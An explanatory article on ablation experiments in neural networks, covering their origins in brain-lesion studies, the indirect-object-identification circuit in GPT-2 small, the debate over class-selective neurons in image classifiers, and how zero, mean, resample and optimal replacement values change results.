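# Conflicting Results from Ablation Experiments on Neural Networks, and the Case for Other Methods

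## What an ablation experiment does and how results can conflict

An ablation experiment disables one part of a trained neural network, without changing or retraining the rest, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. The experimenter disables the part by replacing its output with a value that should carry no relevant information. If the network then gets worse at a task, the experimenter treats this as evidence that the part contributed to that task. Ablation is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks.

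In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues switched off units in a small network that classified 94.6% of a test set of handwritten digits correctly. The network had two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 units. Switching off one unit in the first hidden layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while switching off another lowered it by only 1.4. Switching off a different unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on much larger networks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion parameters. Disabling the 0.1% of neurons that scored highest for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points and on other tasks by 0.4.

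Ablation appeals to researchers partly because it offers a way to test causes, whereas observing a network gives only correlations and had proved unreliable. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews early attempts to explain language models by looking at which words a model weighted most heavily. Later experiments showed that these weights could change dramatically without changing the prediction, and that some of the most prominent parts of a model could be removed with almost no effect.

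### From brain lesions to trained networks

Ablation experiments come from the study of brains. In the late eighteenth century, the anatomist Franz Gall assigned mental faculties to separate regions of the brain. The French physician Pierre Flourens tested this by removing parts of animals' brains, as *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts. Animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance, and animals without a cerebrum lost motor function and judgement. Flourens concluded that cognitive functions are spread across the whole cerebrum. Gall replied that nobody could be sure the effects of a removal stopped at the removed area, and that losing a function does not show the missing part was solely responsible for it, as *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* describes. His objection is sound, even though he was defending his own theory.

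Localisation gained ground anyway. In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient nicknamed "Tan", after the only sound he could make, and linked speech to the damaged area in the left frontal lobe. The finding became a classic, but *A probabilistic map of motor and cognitive functions* notes that later scans of the brains Broca studied showed larger damage, nearer the middle of the brain, than he had described. Ablation results came into open conflict soon afterwards. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* (Wurtz, 2015) describes a nineteenth-century dispute over the location of the primary visual cortex. David Ferrier placed it in the parietal lobe because monkeys with lesions there stared blankly and ran into objects, while Hermann Munk correctly placed it in the occipital lobe. The dispute was settled largely by a better analysis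 of the animals' behaviour.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), he proposed removing components from engineered systems to find out what each contributed. Machine-learning engineers now use the word more broadly. In an "ablation study", they usually rebuild and retrain a system without one feature and compare the scores to show that the feature was worth adding.

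The two procedures can rank the same parts differently. DETR is a network that finds objects in images. Its encoder processes the image and its decoder produces the boxes. DETR's designers had found that removing every encoder block before training lowered average precision by 3.9 points, while taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the decoder's attention layers to be the most sensitive. They then zeroed random weights in the finished network. Zeroing half the weights in the encoder's attention layers lowered a localisation score by 39 points. Doing the same to the decoder layers that take in the encoder's output lowered it by 26 points, and the decoder's other attention layers hardly mattered. The two sets of experiments are only loosely comparable, because they used different scores and removed different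 things. Even so, a mismatch is to be expected because, as *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) points out, removing a component after training is not equivalent to training without it. A network trained without a part can learn some other way to do the job, but a finished network has no further training in which to do so.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the recent disagreements concern transformers, the design behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, that begins as an encoding of the token itself. Each layer then adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the channel through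 which all layers communicate. For layer $l$ the update is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_j h_{l,j} + m_l$$

where $h_{l,j}$ is the output of attention head $j$ and $m_l$ the output of the layer's MLP block.

An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes information from those positions, and adds a transformed version at the current one. The head "attends" most to the tokens with the largest weights. An MLP block works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability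 researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

A head's output is one term in a sum, so an experimenter can replace it without changing the other terms in that layer. But all later heads and MLP blocks take their input from the altered sum, and their outputs may change too. The measured effect therefore combines the head's own contribution with the effects of any changes in these later components.

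### What the measured difference shows

The basic quantity is performance with the part ablated minus performance without the ablation. For a component $c$ in a model $M$,

$$\Delta_c = \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(M(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a_c = \tilde{a}_c)))\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[f(M(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $f$ a score for the output, $a_c$ the component's normal activation and $\tilde{a}_c$ the replacement value, which may be zero, an average, or something else. The "do" notation comes from causal inference and means that the activation is set to this value, whatever it would otherwise have been. A negative $\Delta_c$ means the component was helping. The experimenter chooses the inputs, the score and the replacement value, and each choice can change the result.

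A large drop shows that a part is necessary for the behaviour, at least on those inputs and with everything else running normally, but not that it is sufficient. To test sufficiency, researchers use activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a different input. They run the model on a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, altered so that the behaviour changes. Then they copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour.

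*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses two toy circuits to show that corrupting a component and restoring it can give opposite results. In an AND circuit, component C is active only if A and B both are. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but when both are corrupted, restoring just one does nothing. In an OR circuit, C needs only A or B. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but when both are corrupted, restoring either one is enough. An experimenter who only ablates components one at a time would therefore find A and B in the AND circuit but miss both in the OR circuit.

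Even a necessary part can have a function very different from the one its removal suggests. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) removed single transistors from a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Atari games console, and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of some others stopped only one game. The transistors that only one game needed perform simple operations, such as addition, that the other games happened not to need. Removing them had a real effect, but it would be a mistake to infer from that effect, by the usual reasoning, that some of them are "Donkey Kong transistors" whose purpose is to run that game.

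### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-studied case in a language model is a grammatical task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, built thousands of such prompts from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. For GPT-2 small it averaged 3.56, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The measure is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that favours names over other words. The task remains a standard test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single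 token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier findings are available for comparison.

Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small set of components and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. They worked backwards from the logits, at each step replacing a head's output only along selected paths. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting both from zero.

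| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce a similar signal from what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
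| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do the name movers' job when those are ablated |

To test such a proposal, researchers ablate what lies outside the circuit and see how well the behaviour survives. That is circuit faithfulness, and for IOI the usual measure is

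$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{logit difference of the circuit alone}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}}$$

The IOI circuit scored 87% with the MLP blocks left intact. A score above 100% would mean that the circuit separates the names more strongly than the whole model does, and a negative score would mean that it ranks the wrong name higher.

A circuit can be highly faithful and still be incomplete. If a network has two identical pathways and either is enough, a circuit containing just one of them will pass the faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the logit differences that remained. These were close when the heads were chosen at random, but differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when a search picked the heads to expose differences. So the circuit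 accounts for the intact model's behaviour on average, but not always for the model's behaviour once heads are removed.

### Three kinds of conflict

Ablation results can conflict because experimenters removed the same part in different ways, or because some removed parts one at a time and others removed them together. Ablation results can also conflict with other kinds of evidence.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit with small changes in procedure. They varied whether they ablated whole heads or only particular connections, where the replacement values came from, and whether they ablated at every token position. The circuit had originally scored 87%, but it now scored above 100% under some variants and below 0% under others. Sometimes results conflict because one method is wrong. *When Do Attention-Head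 Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing heads in GPT-2 small before and after the step that mixes the heads' outputs together. The resulting importance scores were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. Zeroing after the mixing step is the wrong method because it does not remove an individual head.

Single and joint ablations gave conflicting results in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, where removing two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well at IOI with any one MLP block after the first knocked out, but could not do the task with all of those blocks knocked out at once. The obvious explanation is redundancy. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two heads do the same job, each looks unimportant until both are gone.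 Brains show the same pattern. Wurtz reports that in monkeys, blindness from damage to the primary visual cortex fades within a month or two, and damage to a deeper structure, the superior colliculus, causes no lasting blindness. Damage to both left a blind region that persisted for as long as the experiments ran. Joint damage can also do less harm than damage to one area alone. A cat that has lost part of the cortex on one side stops orienting towards the opposite side of its visual field, but removing the superior colliculus on the other side of the brain restores the response.

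Ablating all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over, even though other evidence suggests that the name mover heads supply the answer. They attend to the right name, and a separate test found that they copy names in more than 95% of cases, against under 20% for an average head. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar mismatch across the layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters. They put each layer's output straight through the unembedding step to measure how much it directly raised the top token's logit, and compared this with the effect of ablating the layer. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. It ought to lower it by at least that much, since it removes the direct contribution and may disrupt later layers too. The two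 measures were also poorly correlated outside the late layers.

A single result can also be artificial, whether or not it conflicts with another, if the effect comes from the intervention itself and not from the part's normal work. For example, a head might add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. That vector carries no information about Mary or John, but later components rely on it, so zeroing it may ruin the answer. Wang and colleagues suspected something like this when zero ablation gave them noisy results. Supplying a constant is perhaps a function too, but it is not the one the experimenter was looking for. Replacing the head's output with its average is safer than zeroing it, but according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, both zeros and means can push activations outside their normal range.

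Conflicts and artificial results can occur independently. Miller and colleagues argue that mean ablation of the IOI circuit tests only which name the model predicts, given that a name should come next, while zero ablation also tests how the model determines that a name should come next. The two scores may therefore differ even though neither is artificial. An artificial effect, in turn, causes no visible conflict if everyone testing for it uses the same replacement value.

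## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

An early conflict between ablation results began in 2018 and concerned networks that sort images into classes, such as "cat" or "ski resort". Some neurons in these networks, called class-selective neurons, respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind found that ablating these neurons did no more harm than ablating others. Class-selective neurons are easy to understand, and a neuron that prefers pictures of cats looks like the "cat" part of the network, as Meta AI (2020) put it in a blog post. If that were right, ablating class-selective neurons should do more harm.

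### The DeepMind experiments

Morcos and colleagues used three networks. One was small, with two hidden layers, and was trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). The other two were convolutional networks, one with 11 layers trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and one with 50 layers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, and the filter's outputs form a feature map, which the team treated as a single unit. They ablated units by setting them to zero, because they had found that replacing them with their mean did more damage.

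They calculated each unit's selectivity from its average activity on each class of test images:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most strongly, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activity across all other classes. The index ranges from 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class to 1 for a unit that responds to only one. A unit with an average activity of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index gives a low score to a unit that carries a little information about many classes. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activity carries about the class, and got similar results.

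Morcos and colleagues first studied memorisation. A large network can learn a training set with randomly shuffled labels, but only by memorising it. They reasoned that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a unit picked at random is more likely to matter in a network that memorises. They trained networks on datasets with varying fractions of the labels shuffled, then ablated units cumulatively, removing one after another and recording the accuracy at each step until none were left. They did this in several random orders so that the results did not depend on which units went first. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true ones.

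The same pattern appeared when all the labels were true. The team trained 200 identically designed networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five most accurate on new images were more robust to ablation than the five least accurate. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Cumulative ablation was therefore informative about whole networks, at least on this dataset.

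Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the effect of ablating it on the test loss, a measure of the network's error. In the digit network, the rank correlation was 0.095, close to no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units did no more harm than ablating unselective ones.

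Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales units' activity during training, made networks more robust to ablation and their units less selective. They concluded that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network "may be misleading". They had only measured selectivity for classes, and noted that the result might not apply to selectivity for features such as wheels or fur. DeepMind (2018) told the public that individual neurons may be much less important than they seem.

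### Average accuracy and single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran nearly the same experiment but scored it differently. They ablated single units in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, and recorded the accuracy on each class as well as the overall accuracy. If every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is just the average of the class drops:

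$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Delta_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\Delta_c$ the drop for class $c$. With a large $C$, an enormous drop in one class almost disappears.

Suppose a network is tested on 50,000 images, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. It classifies 40 of the 50 waterfalls correctly. Ablating unit A reduces that number to zero and changes no other result. Accuracy on waterfalls falls by 80 percentage points, but overall accuracy falls by 40/50,000, or 0.08 points. Now suppose that ablating unit B makes the network misclassify one more image in each of 200 classes. No class loses more than 2 points, yet overall accuracy falls by 200/50,000, or 0.4 points. Judged by overall accuracy, unit B is five times as important as unit A. If ablating unit A also corrected 40 images that the network had misclassified as waterfalls, overall accuracy would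 not change.

Zhou and colleagues ablated single units in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 types of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points, while overall accuracy fell by much less than half. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class. A few classes improved slightly after each ablation, but Zhou and colleagues saw no meaningful link between those classes and the ablated unit.

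The largest of 365 class drops will be fairly large by chance, even for a unit with no special connection to any class. Zhou and colleagues controlled for much of this effect by randomly rotating the layer's activation space, so that each new direction was a mixture of many units. They then ablated those directions and took the largest class drop for each. These drops were smaller than those for real units, so picking the maximum does not fully explain the concentrated damage.

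Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the DeepMind result. In their data, ablating more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more. They wrote that "both results are compatible", which is true of the measurements. The two groups disagreed about what the measurements implied for studying selective units. Zhou and colleagues had the better case, because average accuracy over hundreds of classes is a poor test of whether a unit helps recognize one of them.

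Even so, selectivity does not reliably predict the effect of ablating a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units' selectivity scores to predict which class each unit's ablation would hurt most. It was right for only 38% of units in networks it had not seen, though that is far above chance with 365 classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weaker relationship. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop its ablation caused for any one class was significant but only about 0.22 in size. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

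Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended the per-class approach to groups of units. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another place classifier, by how much removing each one hurt a given class. They ranked the units on training images and tested the ranking on other images, to guard against units that ranked high by chance. For ski resorts, the top four units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network was tested on telling ski resorts from everything else, where chance accuracy is 50%.

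| Units removed | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Repeating this for every class gave similar results. Removing a class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, and keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points.

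These units were ranked by the damage their removal caused, not by their selectivity, so the experiment shows that each class depends on a few units but not that those units are class-selective. Bau and colleagues found that the units most clearly tied to a visual concept were important to many classes. A snow detector, for example, could help to recognise glaciers and ski slopes as well as ski resorts, and would then get a modest score on the selectivity index despite having an obvious meaning. Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged this difference between classes and features.

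### Comparing units across layers

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a different problem with the original comparison. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, and ablating them tends to do less harm. Pooling the layers can therefore reverse a relationship that holds within each one, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Some invented figures show how:

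| Unit | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 5 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 6 points |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 2 points |

In both layers the more selective unit matters more. Across all four units, though, the two most selective ones matter least.

Amjad and colleagues trained dozens of small, fully connected networks for each setting they studied. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by a selectivity measure of their own, then ablated them cumulatively in rank order. When they ranked all the neurons together by mutual information, removing the low-scoring neurons did more harm than removing neurons at random. Those low-scoring neurons were mostly in the first layer, which extracts general features that later layers need. When they ranked neurons within each layer, removing the high-scoring ones generally did the most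 harm.

This explains only part of the conflict. The separate-layer result held for networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, but it was weak in networks trained with batch normalisation. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks. They also checked the layers separately and still found the negative correlation within the early layers of their CIFAR-10 network, so pooling neurons across layers cannot have produced all of it. Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, also compared units within a single layer. Deleting a selective unit slightly improved performance and deleting unselective ones harmed it, though networks did better with both kinds of unit than with only one kind.

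Amjad and colleagues preferred cumulative ablation because redundancy can hide a neuron's importance. In the first hidden layer of Meyes and colleagues' digit network, for example, ablating unit 12 or unit 19 alone left the network able to recognise most sixes, but ablating both made it misclassify a large share of them.

### Changing selectivity during training

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that relying on single-unit ablation might explain the conflicting results. Ablating a trained network cannot show whether it had to learn selective neurons during training. So they changed the training instead of ablating the trained networks.

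Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise a loss. Leavitt and Morcos added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the usual loss for classifiers, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. In the second term, $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selectivity, a negative $\alpha$ penalises it, and $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary training. They left out the output layer because it has to be selective to identify the class.

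They trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with 20 copies of each network at each setting.

| Network | Change in average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, $\alpha = -1$ | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, $\alpha = -3$ | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | Cut by a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
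| ResNet20 | Cut by a factor of about 20 | Changed by about 2 points |
| VGG16 | Cut by a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |
| ResNet18, $\alpha = 5$ | Increased | Fell to about 25% |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest value they tried.

A network could in principle satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In ResNet20, some units stopped responding to any input under positive $\alpha$, so they also checked whether this explained the drop in accuracy. Switching to an activation function that prevents the problem made the units respond again but did not restore the accuracy.

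If ablating a selective neuron does no harm, the neuron may be useless or another one may be doing the same job. A penalty on selectivity during training avoids this ambiguity because it acts on all the units at once, leaving few selective duplicates to take over. The networks trained with the penalty still classified well, so networks of these types can learn the task with very little selectivity in single units.

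These results do not show what selective units do in a network that has them, because a network trained with the penalty has different weights throughout and may have learned another way to classify images. The bed unit in AlexNet could be essential for recognising youth hostels even if a differently trained AlexNet would manage without one. The two-point gain in ResNet18 is also hard to interpret. Lower selectivity may have caused it directly, but many constraints on training improve accuracy on new images, and this one might have helped for some other reason. Similarly, a strong reward for selectivity competes with the classification term, and this could do harm in ways other than producing dead units, which were ruled out. The accuracy figures are also averages over all classes, so they do not address Zhou and colleagues' objection. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020)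 took the results to mean that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding networks, which is a stronger conclusion than they support.

### Later work on selective neurons

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, investigated why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

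Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the early and intermediate layers, with $\alpha = -20$. Applying the penalty from the start reduced accuracy for the rest of training. Starting it at epoch 1, or at any later point up to epoch 5, left accuracy almost as high as with no penalty. They suggest that selectivity matters in the first epoch because the layers represent images in similar ways at that stage, so later layers can make direct use of crude class information from earlier ones. On this account, the selective neurons in the early layers of a finished network are left over from early training and are no longer needed.

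That explanation is plausible but not established. A strong penalty might disrupt learning in other ways while the weights are still close to random, and a weak one ($\alpha = -1$) made little difference whenever it started. The ablation evidence is also mixed. In the early and intermediate layers, ablating selective units did more harm early in training than later, but ablating random units did even more harm at every epoch. In the last group of layers, ablating selective units did more harm than ablating random ones throughout training. So even by overall accuracy, the answer to the question from 2018 depends on the layers tested.

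Researchers have since run comparable experiments on other kinds of networks, often with better controls. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) selected 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M, a small language model, because they matched neurons in GPT-2. Zeroing them damaged the model's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers in the same proportions. Matching the layers avoids the pooling problem that Amjad and colleagues identified.

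*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "bank". The model picked the right sense 73% of the time. Ablating these neurons lowered this by 8 points, while ablating neurons that did not distinguish the senses lowered it by less than 1 point. Removing neurons selective for the financial sense made sentences about financial institutions harder for the model to predict, but not sentences about river banks. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that ablating class-specific neurons in an audio model made it worse at recognising anger and happiness in speech and changed its recognition of other emotions only slightly. But the same procedure improved recognition of country and pop music. As with the image classifiers, an average over classes would have hidden some of these effects.

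According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), it is still unsettled whether training should favour neurons with a single clear meaning. The review cites one study in which making neurons less specialised improved performance and another in which specialisation rose with a model's capacity.

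## What replaces the removed part

Changing the value that replaces a component's output can reverse the result of an ablation. Replacing outputs with their mean did more damage than replacing them with zero in the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied, but it does less damage in GPT-2 small.

### The replacement methods

In the table, $a(x)$ is the component's normal output on input $x$, and $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same task. $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, and $M_{\tilde{a}}(x)$ is its prediction with the component set to $\tilde{a}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two predictions are.

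| Method | Replacement value $\tilde{a}$ | Depends on the current input? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | No |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(X')]$ | No |
| Resample | $a(X')$ | No |
| Counterfactual | $a(\pi(x))$ | Yes |
| Counterfactual mean | $\mathbb{E}[a(\pi(X'))]$ | No |
| Gaussian noise | $a(x) + Z$, with $Z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$ | Yes |
| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_{\tilde{a}} \mathbb{E}_X[\mathcal{L}(M_{\tilde{a}}(X), M(X))]$ | No |

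The counterfactual methods need a rule, $\pi$, that turns each prompt into a matched prompt that lacks the information the task depends on. For IOI, the rule swaps in three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer. For a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, the rule changes 1732 to 1701, which makes almost any ending acceptable. Researchers have to invent a rule for every new task, and some tasks may not have a good one.

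*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls an ablation "total" if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and "partial" otherwise. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original prompt, and Gaussian noise is partial because it is added to the original value.

Even a total ablation can preserve a lot. Mean ablation removes what varies between the task's inputs but keeps what is the same for all of them, while zero ablation removes both.

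### Three toy units

Very small examples show how the methods give different results. In these examples, each unit outputs a single number, and the gap is the average squared difference between the network's normal output and its output after the ablation.

| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs 5; later layers add it to the result | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs +1 or −1 equally often; later layers add its square | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
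| Outputs +1 or −1 equally often; later layers add it unchanged | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first unit outputs 5 on every input. Zero ablation shifts the result by 5 each time, so the unit looks vital. Mean ablation replaces its output with the same 5, so the result doesn't change and the unit looks idle.

The second unit outputs only +1 or −1, and the later layers square that output, so they normally get 1. Mean ablation replaces the output with its mean, 0, so the later layers get 0 instead and the unit looks vital. Resampling replaces it with +1 or −1, which still squares to 1, so the unit looks unused.

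Only the third unit passes on information the network can use to distinguish inputs. Mean ablation cannot distinguish this unit from the second. Resampling can, but it doubles the gap because it supplies the wrong sign half the time, which gives an error of 2 and a squared error of 4.

Whether zero or the mean gives the right answer for the first unit depends on the question. The network needs a 5 from somewhere, but it doesn't need this unit to compute anything. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) describes the same difference in transformers. Zeroing a component is equivalent to deleting it, and mean ablation to replacing it with a fixed bias term.

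### Deletion and spoofing

According to Li and Janson, a replacement value can disrupt the network in two ways. "Deletion" removes information that the component normally carries about the input, and "spoofing" inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may make the network process the input as if it were a different input. It may also conflict with information from other components and put the later layers into a state that never arose in training.

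Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, each with its own label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, the sensible output would be 50% for each label. Li and Janson measure loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they diverge. The 50% output would give a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier assigns 100% probability to the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Since the component is the same in both cases, the whole difference comes from spoofing.

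Miller and colleagues found that the choice of replacement changed the result in Pythia-2.8B, a language model that can recall whether a well-known athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced the activations of all the model's components with their means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%. A model that had only lost the information would sometimes have guessed right, so the second replacement must have supplied a wrong answer every time.

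### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

Li and Janson argue that a measure of importance should capture deletion and as little spoofing as possible. They therefore propose optimal ablation to measure how well the model could have done at the task without the component's information.

Their proof that no total ablation gives a smaller gap is short. Let $g(\tilde{a})$ be the average loss when the component has the same value $\tilde{a}$ on every input:

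$$g(\tilde{a}) = \mathbb{E}_X[\mathcal{L}(M_{\tilde{a}}(X), M(X))]$$

The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's, so the intact model has zero loss and $g(\tilde{a})$ is the gap. By definition, $a^*$ minimises $g$, so the optimal gap is $\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*)$.

Any other total ablation draws its replacement value $A$ from some distribution. (For zero and mean ablation, the draw always gives the same value.) Since $A$ is independent of the input, knowing that the draw gave $\tilde{a}$ is no help in guessing which input the model is processing. The average loss over those draws is therefore just $g(\tilde{a})$, and the method's overall gap is the average over all draws:

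$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value that goes into it. The argument does not cover partial ablations. A counterfactual value changes with the input and may suit each input better than any constant.

Li and Janson conclude that if a total ablation gives a larger gap than the best constant, the excess must be due to spoofing, because the constant removes just as much information about the input. This follows from how they define the two effects. It does not prove that the smallest gap is the correct measure of importance, and they acknowledge that "importance" has no definition precise enough to decide this.

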